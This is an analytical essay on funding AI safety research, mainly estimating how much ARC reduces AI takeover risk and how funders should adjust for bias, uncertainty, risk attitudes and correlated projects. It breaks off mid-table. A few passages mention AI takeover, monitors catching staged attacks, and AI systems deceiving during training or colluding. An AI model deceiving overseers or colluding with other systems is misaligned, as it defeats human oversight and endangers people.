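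The estimate for technical research is top-down. Sempere assumed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, with 300 to 10,000 people working for an average of three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 each a year. For example, 1,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $500 million. If they lowered the risk by 0.2 points, that would be $25 million per basis point. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community had done more good than he assumed, with fewer people working for less time, but that each person had cost more.

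On these figures, ARC reduces risk at about one eightieth of the median cost per basis point for technical research. That low cost follows from Christiano's large estimate of 40 basis points and ARC's small budget, so it isn't new evidence in ARC's favour, and anyone who doubts the estimate should doubt the cost just as much. The estimate is also bold, because it has ARC contributing in a few years a fifth of the 200 basis points at the top of Sempere's range for the entire community.

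The 2023 microdoom model implies that the field has reduced risk by at least 1,000 basis points (ten percentage points), which is five times the top of Sempere's range and 1,000 times the bottom. A top-down check therefore cannot prove that 2% is wrong. Someone who thinks the field has removed ten percentage points of risk can fairly easily believe that ARC will remove another 0.4, but someone who thinks it has removed a tenth of a point would have to believe that ARC will do four times as much as everybody else has done so far.

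### What safety is worth and what it costs

Other published figures are much higher. In 2021 one forum user suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available. The research group Rethink Priorities considered a hypothetical project that spends $8–20 billion to lower existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, which is $133–333 million per basis point. (*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives this figure as $1.6–4 million, apparently through an arithmetic mistake.) The grant-maker Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point.

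The highest figures generally show how much a reduction in risk is worth, but a funder with a limited budget needs to know how cheaply somebody can provide it. Sempere compares this with a pair of headphones that he valued at $6,000 or more but could buy for under $500, so it would have been foolish to pay $6,000 for them just because they were worth that much to him.

The value of reducing existential risk is far above its price. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, lowering a person's risk of death by one basis point is worth $1,000 to them, or $340 billion across 340 million Americans. That total is a million times the price implied by Christiano's estimate and ARC's 2024 spending. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk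 could be justified under most of the assumptions he tried, even if future generations count for nothing. This is a strong argument for governments to spend more on safety, but it doesn't help choose between ARC and METR, because both look like excellent value at $340 billion per basis point.

A donor deciding between AI safety and global health can reasonably compare the cost of a basis point with the cost of saving lives directly. If every catastrophe would kill everybody, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the best health charities need, saving that many would cost $40 million, so a basis point (100 microdooms) would be worth $4 billion. Once the donor has chosen AI safety, the relevant comparison is with the best other safety project.

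### A calculator with a wrong input

Hazem's career calculator is a good example of how such models go wrong. As a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, he was choosing between working on AI safety and earning money to give away. His calculator combined the probability of an AI catastrophe, the 5% reduction per doubling, the years he could work before AI overtook human researchers, a beginner's productivity, and the chance that somebody equally good would take the job instead. It estimated that a career in AI safety would do as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

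Hazem tried to make every assumption modest. He put the probability of catastrophe at 0.75%, a figure he attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Nearly six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 forecast by Samotsvety that did not exist. He had used the AI model Claude to find sources and could not work out where the 0.75% came from. He left the article up but warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and said he could endorse it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

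The correction strengthened his conclusion, since a higher risk makes safety work more valuable. The forecaster who found the errors thought the other inputs looked about right, and had made an independent estimate that roughly agreed with the corrected calculator. But one input had been too low by a factor of 33, and the error wasn't apparent from the answer. Nobody can observe whether a career in AI safety is worth $5 million a year or $150 million, so the only way to catch such an error is to check each input against its source.

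Agreement between models can also mislead, because people copy inputs from one another. The figure of 5–10% per doubling came from a comment on an earlier career estimate, and Hazem adopted the lower end. Two calculators that both use it are not independent evidence that it is right.

Hazem's model also left out the possibility that safety research does harm, which one commenter considered its biggest omission. Hazem suggested a simple correction. If each doubling of the field has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, the average cut is 8%. Applying the same correction to both ends of the range gives 4–8% per doubling. An organisation adding 1% to the field's effort would then remove 0.06–0.11% of the risk, and ARC would have to be 17 to 35 times as productive as average.

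### The optimizer's curse

When people select the highest of several estimates, it tends to be too high, even if every estimate was careful and honest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten projects would each remove 0.4% of takeover risk. An evaluator estimates each one separately, with a typical error of a factor of three in either direction. The errors are as likely to be low as high, so none of the ten estimates is biased by itself. But the highest will typically be about 2.2%, more than five times the true figure, because the project ranked first is the one with the largest overestimate. With 100 such projects, the highest estimate will typically be about 6%. A funder who picks the top-ranked project will nearly always get a smaller reduction in risk than the evaluator estimated.

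Some projects are better than others, so the project with the highest estimate is usually better than average, but its estimate is usually too high. This overestimation is worst when the estimates are very noisy and the projects are quite similar. Estimates of reduced takeover risk are extremely noisy.

The curse applies to Christiano's 2% even if he has no bias towards his own organisation. He considered many ways to spend his time and chose the one that looked best to him, and an option was more likely to look best if he overestimated it. Donors then select again, because they pay most attention to organisations that make impressive claims.

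Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in 2011, when he worked at GiveWell. Some donors were multiplying rough guesses to estimate each charity's expected value, then giving to the charity with the highest estimate. Karnofsky thought this was a fundamental mistake, even when the guesses were unbiased. Donors already know something about how much good charities usually do, and they should combine an estimate with that knowledge instead of replacing it. If a bathroom scale shows that a friend weighs 400 kilograms, the scale is probably broken. Similarly, an estimate that a charity is a thousand times better than other good charities is partly evidence that the estimate is wrong.

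He also thought that people who adjusted their estimates downward rarely adjusted them enough. The longer he and his GiveWell colleagues examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more "unwarranted optimism" they found in it. GiveWell was studying health programmes, which have trials, death rates and known costs. Estimates of the effect on takeover risk have none of these, so there is reason to expect at least as much hidden optimism in them.

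### Founders judging their own work

Christiano is also judging his own organisation, and founders are often too optimistic about their chances. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs in the 1980s, 81% put their odds of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Far fewer new businesses survive than these answers imply.

Some people in AI safety recognise the same tendency in themselves. In the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, about risks of suffering on a vast scale, one writer says that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, the writer included, are probably biased towards believing that it does more good than harm. This bias can arise without dishonesty, because people choose work they believe in, spend their days with others who believe in it, and hear arguments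 for it more often than arguments against it.

Christiano's estimate looks unlike a typical founder's, though. He thinks ARC will probably fail, gives one of its two main bets a less than even chance of success, and has said that failure may become clear within a year. He seems to be trying to be accurate, and a 10% estimate of success leaves less room for optimism than a 90% estimate would.

Small amounts of optimism in each part of a calculation compound into a large amount in the result. The value of ARC's main goal is the chance that ARC succeeds, multiplied by the share of those successes that nobody else would have achieved and by the share of takeover risk that success removes. If Christiano is too optimistic about each of these by a factor of 1.5, an error that wouldn't look unreasonable by itself, the product is too high by a factor of 3.4.

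This kind of bias needs its own correction, separate from the one for the optimizer's curse. If founders usually overestimate their impact by a factor of two, a funder should first halve a founder's estimate and then allow for the remaining random error. An outsider's estimate of ARC would need only the second step, although its random error would probably be larger because outsiders know less about the work.

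### Shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate towards what is typical of similar projects. The size of the move depends on which is more uncertain, the estimate or the project's likely distance from the typical value. It makes sense to do this on a logarithmic scale here, because both uncertainties are better described as "within a factor of five" than as "within two percentage points". The formula is:

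ln(shrunk value) = w × ln(estimate) + (1 − w) × ln(typical value)

The weight w, which determines how much the estimate counts, is:

w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true impact across projects on the logarithmic scale, and E is the variance of the estimate's error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

Under the doubling model, an average organisation that adds 1% to the field's effort removes 0.07–0.14% of the risk, which suggests a typical value of about 0.1%. ARC's estimate is 2%. If V and E are equal, w is one half and the answer is the geometric mean, √(0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.45%. This is less than a quarter of the original estimate, even though that estimate and the typical value have equal weight.

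More careful work on the estimate can change the answer a lot. If the estimate's typical error on the logarithmic scale halves, E falls to a quarter of V and w rises to 0.8, so the answer becomes 0.1^0.2 × 2^0.8 ≈ 1.1%. If the error doubles instead, w falls to 0.2.

| Error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Shrunk value | Takeover risk falls from 20% to | Cost per basis point at $13.5 million |
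|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large as the spread between projects | 0.8 | 1.1% | 19.78% | $0.6 million |
| As large as the spread | 0.5 | 0.45% | 19.91% | $1.5 million |
| Twice as large as the spread | 0.2 | 0.18% | 19.96% | $3.7 million |

All three prices are below the $5.4 million that Sempere considered attractive. At least at its 2024 level of spending, ARC could have much less impact than estimated and still be worth funding. If it spent $45 million over three years and achieved no more, the prices would be about $2 million, $5 million and $12 million, and the case for funding it would depend much more on the size of the error.

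The answer also depends on the choice of typical project. ARC has a well-known founder and has already produced METR, so it might be fairer to compare it with other organisations that have strong records. If those typically remove 0.3% of the risk, the answer with equal uncertainty rises from 0.45% to 0.77%. But comparing ARC only with organisations that turned out to be very successful would assume most of what the funder is trying to find out.

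Funders should also avoid shrinking an estimate twice for the same reason. Christiano has thought about these questions for many years, and his 10% may already partly reflect how often ambitious research succeeds. A funder who has lowered that 10% to 5% after looking at drug trials or mathematical conjectures has done some of the shrinkage, and should treat the 5% as less noisy in any further correction.

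Shrinkage can change which project looks best. The rival in the earlier comparison, which produces tools and trained people directly, had an estimate of 0.8%. Its results are easier to observe, so its estimate might have half as much error as ARC's. With the same typical value of 0.1%, the rival's estimate shrinks to about 0.53%, while ARC's falls from 2% to 0.45%, so the rival now looks slightly better. If both estimates had the same error, they would shrink by the same rule and ARC would stay ahead. This correction changes what to expect from each project, whether or not the funder dislikes taking risks.

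### The danger of shrinking too much

Many research funders object that strong shrinkage would make them miss the projects that matter most. Impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects achieve far more than the rest. In the unequal version of the microdoom model, most of the benefit comes from a tenth of the people. A funder who treats every claim of exceptional impact as a mistake will also reject the projects that really are exceptional.

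The 0.45% is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which means that in percentage points the possible values extend much further above the median than below it, and the average is therefore higher. If the spread between projects and the error in the estimate are both a factor of five, the average is about 0.85%. A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should use the average.

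The formula also assumes that impact follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with very few extreme projects. If exceptional projects are more common than that, it would be better to model them directly. Suppose that among 100 projects, 95 each remove 0.1% of takeover risk and five each remove 2%, so the five provide more than half of the total benefit. Suppose also that an evaluator gives an estimate of about 2% to only half of the excellent projects, and mistakenly gives the same estimate to one in twenty of the ordinary ones. About 2.5 excellent projects and 4.75 ordinary ones will then have estimates of about 2%.

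A project with such an estimate has a 34% chance of being excellent (2.5 out of 7.25), and its expected effect is about 0.75%. That is well below 2%, so the funder should still be sceptical, but it is seven and a half times the effect of an ordinary project. Funding every project with a high estimate would mean backing about two ordinary projects for each excellent one, which could be a very good use of money.

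Heavy tails make a claimed 2% reduction more likely to be true, but every ambitious founder can cite them in reply to sceptics, so they don't justify accepting the estimates as they stand. A funder needs evidence that an ordinary project would be unlikely to produce. A result five times as likely to come from an excellent project as from an ordinary one would raise the 34% to 72% and the expected effect to about 1.5%. For ARC, explaining the small trained networks in AlgZoo might be evidence this strong. A longer and more detailed argument for the 2% would not be, since the founders of ordinary projects can write those too.

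## Whether a small chance of a large cut is as good as a certain small one

Suppose a funder must choose between two projects that cost the same. A team of engineers is certain to cut takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, perhaps by closing known gaps in the monitoring of AI agents. A team of theorists has a 10% chance of cutting the risk to 16% and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The theorists are a simplified version of ARC, without the smaller paths.

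If the funder backs the theorists, the chance of takeover is 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 20% = 19.6%. In 1,000 possible futures, the theorists succeed in 100, and 16 of those end in takeover. They fail in the other 900, and 180 of those end in takeover. The total is 196, the same as with the engineers, so someone who cares only about whether takeover happens should be indifferent between the two.

The engineers and the theorists each have a 0.4% chance (1 in 250) of preventing a takeover that would otherwise have happened. Many people would still choose the engineers because their effect is certain, but the engineers are only certain to change the probability of a takeover.

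Being cautious about how the future turns out doesn't favour the engineers either. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. In one version of her theory, an 80% chance of a good outcome counts as only 0.64 (0.8²). If a future without takeover is worth 1 and a takeover is worth 0, either project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 80.4%, which raises the weighted value from 0.64 to about 0.6464. That gain of 0.0064 is 60% larger than the 0.004 a risk-neutral person would see, but it is the same for both projects.

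Caution could also make both projects less attractive. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) discusses the claim that a cautious person should put less value on preventing human extinction, because survival carries large risks of its own. Someone who fears that the future could go terribly even without a takeover might likewise put less value on preventing one, but they would still have no reason to prefer the engineers.

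### Wanting to make a difference

A funder who prefers the engineers must care about something besides the outcome, such as how much the funder personally lowers the risk. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use "difference-making risk aversion" to mean preferring a sure contribution to an uncertain one with the same average. They think this attitude is common among donors, but argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better.

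The conflict can be large. Suppose a funder values a cut in risk at the square root of its size in percentage points, so a cut four times as large counts only twice as much. The engineers score √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and the theorists score 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. Even if the theorists' success would eliminate takeover risk, they would score only 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45. The funder would still choose the engineers, to be sure that the money had some effect. That would leave the risk at 19.6% instead of 18%, which means 16 more takeovers in 1,000 futures.

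Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this attitude can favour an option that is worse by any standard based only on how the world turns out. The numbers below measure how good the world is, and the 22 includes a bonus of 2.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Suppose that without our help the world would end up at either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Option A adds 10 in both cases, which leaves the world at 10 or 20. Option B adds 22 in the first case and nothing in the second, which leaves it at 22 or 10. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and only B can reach 22, so B stochastically dominates A. Someone who badly wants to make a difference will still choose A, because A is certain to add something.

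The same attitude can also make a group of donors do worse. In another of their examples, two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, equal to, say, a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will save four. If both want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of 3.8 lives. If both had chosen the risky one, they would certainly have saved four.

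A defender could reply that people know much more about what they will add to the world than about how good it will be overall, so focusing on their own contribution is a sensible rule of thumb. That is reasonable when the overall outcome is hard to know, but here the funder already knows that both projects leave the same risk of takeover. Greaves and colleagues also accept that people may want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning, and they do not call that wrong, but it is a poor reason for a foundation to accept a higher chance of takeover.

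Projects that can do harm raise a further problem. *Better difference-making views* points out that nearly any action might backfire, including in ways nobody could foresee, so people who are especially averse to causing harm will tend to do nothing. Doing nothing would leave the risk of takeover at 20%.

### When the 10% is itself a guess

The funder may also trust the engineers' figure more because it is partly based on measurement, while the theorists' 10% is entirely a judgement. The engineers can measure how often their monitors catch staged attacks, although turning that rate into a change in takeover risk still takes judgement.

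Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are well established. In the standard example, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Similarly, an ambiguity-averse funder might accept the 10% as the best guess and still rate the project lower because that probability is uncertain. Thinking that the 10% is too high is a separate concern, and a reason to lower the estimate itself.

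A common model scores each option by a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected results the funder considers plausible. Suppose the theorists' chance of success could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Their expected cut in takeover risk is then between 0.04 and 0.76 percentage points. If the funder puts 70% weight on the lower figure, the theorists score about 0.26 (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.76), well below the engineers' 0.4.

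But a funder who dislikes uncertainty about takeover itself may prefer the theorists. ARC's approach is a backup for existing methods, so it should help most when the danger is greatest. The table illustrates this with two equally likely views of the danger.

| | Takeover risk if existing methods are strong | Takeover risk if they are weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 10% | 30% | 20% |
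| Engineers | 9.6% | 29.6% | 19.6% |
| Theorists | 9.9% | 29.3% | 19.6% |

The engineers remove 0.4 points on either view, while the theorists might remove only 0.1. A funder who wants a dependable contribution will choose the engineers, but one who wants to limit how bad things could get will choose the theorists, because they reduce the higher figure to 29.3%.

Greaves and colleagues admit that their case against ambiguity aversion is weaker, because an ambiguity-averse person need not choose stochastically dominated options. But groups can still lose out. Suppose one person wins if a black ball is drawn from their chosen urn, and another wins if a red one is. A win saves 10 lives with the urn whose mix of balls is known, and slightly more with the urn whose mix is unknown. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so they would save more lives by both choosing the unknown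 urn. If each dislikes ambiguity in their own contribution, however, both will choose the known one.

### How much these attitudes change the rankings

In a report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy (2023) modelled how attitudes like these would affect a donor's choice of charity. The table shows some results. A score of 3 means about 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, a score of 5 means 100,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

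| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Slightly averse to ambiguity | More averse to ambiguity | Averse to bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project to reduce existential risk | 5.0 | −5.3 | 3.7 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Conservative project to reduce existential risk | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

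The risky project goes from the best in the table to the worst when the donor is moderately averse to making no difference. It is less likely than the conservative project to have any effect, and more likely to increase the risk. Its score is negative because it could do harm, since a project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero. With stronger ambiguity aversion, the conservative project still scores 4.4, or about 25,000 units per $1,000. A funder with this attitude should therefore worry more that ARC's work could backfire than that it will probably fail.

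In the column for donors averse to making no difference, a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe. The engineers and the theorists each have a 0.4% chance of doing that, so this attitude gives no reason to choose between them, but it does give a reason to fund mosquito nets instead of AI safety. Rethink Priorities gives a test in which a donor chooses between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. According to one of the models, a donor who would insist on at least 3% should not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the study.

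These scores depend heavily on guesses, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size. For example, both existential-risk projects in the table are assumed to have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. If the effects lasted 100 to 1,000 years instead, the risky project's expected-value score would fall from 5.0 to 3.2, about the same as the hen campaigns' score.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

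Another objection is that multiplying probabilities by values can justify absurd gambles. In "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. However much the victim doubts the promise, the stranger can make the promised reward large enough that handing over the wallet looks worthwhile.

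*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives a version of this choice in which a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save one life, or fund research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism is the view that any sure benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous one.

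Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it seems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

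Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts every swap reckless, and anyone who refuses at least one timid, meaning someone for whom no increase in the reward, however large, could make up for a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which breaks a basic rule of consistent comparison.

They find timidity troubling even when the probabilities are not tiny. If a gamble has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, it would surely be better for it to save 10,000 in 99% of the cases where it works and 999 in the rest. After 1,000 such changes to the same cases, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, and in the other 0.1% where it used to save 1,000, it saves nobody. A timid theory may have to reject this final gamble, although each change looked clearly worthwhile.

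Timid theories can also make the value of an act depend strangely on distant events. If there is an upper limit on how good the world can be, helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might be almost worthless because life had already gone wonderfully in remote galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt, and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. Few people are comfortable with that conclusion, and Wilkinson says he finds it counterintuitive too.

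Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off doesn't work well either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years could count as one likely outcome or as countless slightly different lives, each too improbable to matter. Whether the chance mattered would then depend on how finely someone divided up the outcomes.

### Whose probability counts?

Neither ARC's 10% chance of success nor the resulting 1-in-250 chance of preventing a takeover is close to these extremes. But a $1,000 donation has only about a 1-in-3.4-million chance of preventing a takeover, if the benefit is spread evenly over the $13.5 million that three years of ARC's work might cost. The figure for the whole field comes from the earlier estimate that three more years of its work would remove 6–11% of the risk.

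| Who acts | Chance of preventing a takeover |
|---|---|
| One donor giving ARC $1,000 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| ARC, over three years | 1 in 250 |
| The whole field, over three years | between 1 in 83 and 1 in 45 |

Even the donor's chance is far larger than the one in a trillion trillion that Greaves and colleagues use in their example of a donation to prevent extinction. It is also in the range that people take seriously in ordinary life. They wear seat belts on short car journeys, for example, when the chance that the belt will save their life is less than one in a million. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out wearing seat belts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors.

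The case for ARC doesn't depend on counting trillions of future lives either. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive today, a $1,000 donation with a 1-in-3.4-million chance of preventing it would save about 2,400 lives on average. The best health charities save about 0.2 lives for the same amount. Even if the estimate of ARC's effect were a thousand times too high, the donation would still save 2.4 lives on average. These figures may be badly wrong, but only because the probability is hard to estimate.

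A cut-off would also make the decision depend on how many people share the cost. If 13,500 donors could each give $1,000 but all ignored chances below one in a million, none would give, and together they would pass up a 1-in-250 chance of preventing a takeover. One rich donor with the same rule would pay the entire $13.5 million. Expected value avoids this inconsistency because it weighs a smaller donation's lower chance of helping against its lower cost.

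People who dislike having no effect could apply that attitude to what their group achieves rather than to what they achieve individually. Greaves and colleagues note that this would have stopped Rio and Renzo from both choosing the safe project. But they ask why the group should include only those two rather than everybody, and suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the outcome itself.

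In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls ARC a gamble, but says that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to someone whose only objection is that ARC will probably fail, but it doesn't raise ARC's own chance of success.

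## Spreading money across several gambles

We can check Christiano's remark about equally promising projects by assuming that ten projects each have a 10% chance of success, as he thinks ARC does, and that their results are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

If each project removes 2% of the takeover risk that the others leave, ten projects remove about 18%, and it takes about 34 to halve the risk (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). Three years of ARC's work at its 2024 spending would cost $13.5 million, so 34 projects of that size would cost about $460 million. Large funders could afford that, but they would struggle to find 34 projects as good as ARC is assumed to be.

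The 65% and the 18% are consistent. On Christiano's numbers, a success removes about a fifth of the risk on average (2% ÷ 10%). Ten projects produce one success on average, so together they remove slightly less than a fifth of the risk, because their effects overlap.

### Projects that fail together

The weak point in this calculation is independence. Suppose instead that all ten projects rely on one assumption, for example that people can still recognise malicious behaviour by a superhuman AI when somebody points it out. If the assumption has a one-in-three chance of being true, and each project then succeeds 30% of the time, each still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success is now:

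1/3 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 32%

The ten projects still produce one success on average, but now about three succeed in a third of futures and none succeed in the rest.

| Projects | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, if they share the assumption | Risk removed, if independent | Risk removed, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 18% | 15% |
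| 34 | 97% | 33% | 50% | 29% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% | 87% | 33% |

The last two columns assume that each success removes a fifth of the remaining risk. With the shared assumption, no number of projects can remove more than a third of the risk on average, so halving it this way is impossible.

Correlation between projects does little harm when there are only a few of them. For a funder who cares only about the average risk, correlation matters because successes overlap, so the third solution to a problem adds less than the first. If every success prevented different takeovers, ten correlated projects would lower the average risk by as much as ten independent ones.

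Improving the projects doesn't help much either. If researchers doubled each project's chance to 20%, ten independent projects would have an 89% chance of at least one success, but ten that share the assumption would still have only 33%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about start-ups. In its model, companies with the same sector, location or type of founder tend to do well or badly together, and improving each company's odds reduced the risk of a poor overall result only gradually. A weakly correlated group of companies could also be a better investment than a more correlated group, even if each company's own odds were lower.

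### Why a backup is worth more than its odds suggest

Christiano thinks AI safety is close to the correlated case, because whole families of existing methods would fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for such shared weaknesses by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems learning to deceive early in training, AI systems colluding with one another, or developers refusing to pay the extra cost of safety.

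Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and learning from a supervisor weaker than the model all fit easily into today's standard training, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, shares only one such condition with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Those two would make a better pair than any two of the first three, if developers can combine them.

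Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument rather than experiments. Some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception, but they write in the text that it may be. Counting conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. Still, the overlap among the three popular techniques fits Christiano's argument and doesn't depend on the doubtful entries.

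They did not assess ARC's approach. The most common weakness in their table, which affects six of the seven techniques, is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways. ARC wants to predict how a model will generalise, so its method could address this weakness. It would probably have a different weakness, which is that developers would have to pay for extra computation.

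A backup can be valuable even if it is much less likely to work than the methods it backs up. Suppose existing methods would fail in 25 of 100 possible futures, the middle of Christiano's range. Researchers could develop a similar method that works in 75 futures, but if existing methods would have been enough in 74 of those, it helps in only one. A backup that works in 10 futures, and whose success is unrelated to whether existing methods work, would help in an average of 2.5 of the 25 futures where they fail. All of these figures except the 25 are illustrative.

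Similarly, if a funder adds an eleventh project that shares the ten correlated projects' assumption, the chance of at least one success rises by only 0.3 percentage points. An independent project with the same 10% chance of success would raise it by 6.8 points, and even one with a 0.5% chance would raise it slightly more than the eleventh correlated project.

Sometimes one approach's failure makes another more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that a basic research problem occasionally has only one right approach, and nobody knows which it is. If exactly one of ten approaches is right, and is certain to work if tried, each has a 10% chance of success, but funding all ten guarantees it.

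A funder should not add a bonus for any of this to Christiano's 2%. He was estimating ARC's effect on total risk, so his estimate should already reflect that success matters most when existing methods fail. The funder should instead correct the estimates for conventional projects, if those estimates ignored how much the projects overlap.

ARC could fail for some of the same reasons as other alignment research. Christiano says that the most ambitious work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is quite similar to ARC's agenda, though he thinks it is significantly less likely to succeed. Both depend on finding explanations with a feasible amount of work, so funding both is less of a hedge than it looks. And if superhuman AI arrives next year, all slow research is likely to fail. A funder worried about that would also want something that could help within months,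 such as better security at AI companies.

### Diminishing returns

Investors usually diversify to make their returns less variable. A funder who cares only about whether takeover happens doesn't have that reason, but should often diversify anyway because each additional dollar spent on the same gamble reduces the risk by less.

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success with $10 million and a 14% chance with $20 million, because the first $10 million pays for the best researchers and the most promising problems. A funder with $20 million could give it all to one such agenda, for a 14% chance of success, or split it equally between two independent ones, for a 19% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9²).

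The advantage of splitting the money comes entirely from diminishing returns. If the second $10 million were as productive as the first, a single agenda would have a 20% chance of success. Splitting would then be slightly worse, because both agendas would succeed in 1% of futures and the second success would add nothing.

Splitting the money has less of an advantage when the agendas' chances of success are correlated. If both agendas depend on the one-in-three assumption from earlier, splitting gives a 17% chance of success. If each would succeed in 60% of the futures where the other does, splitting gives 14%, the same as putting all the money into one agenda.

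A simple rule covers most cases with independent agendas and steadily diminishing returns. The next dollar should go to the agenda with the highest value of:

p′ / (1 − p)

Here p is the agenda's current chance of success and p′ is how much another dollar would raise it. The rule also works for larger amounts. After the first agenda has received $10 million, another $10 million would raise its chance of success by 4 percentage points. Dividing 4% by 0.9, the agenda's current chance of failure, gives about 4.4%. The second $10 million should go to an unfunded second agenda if it would give that agenda more than a 4.4% chance of success.

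That also shows when a clearly better project should get all the money. If the second agenda had only a 3% chance, splitting the $20 million would give a 12.7% chance, less than the 14% from giving it all to the first. But the funder should shrink both estimates before comparing them.

Concentrating the money is also better when a project needs to reach a certain size. Suppose $10 million gives an agenda a 1% chance of success and $20 million gives it 14%, because it needs a full team and a lot of computing to achieve much. Splitting $20 million between two such agendas would give only about a 2% chance that either succeeds. A minimum size is less likely to matter for ARC, whose five researchers can make progress on theory, than for a group that has to train large models.

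### Running rival approaches at the same time

Economists studied similar choices in military research during the Cold War. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force pay for several competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development. He thought the case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

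In a 1961 article he illustrated this with a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the example. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design and chooses a good one if there is one.

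| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
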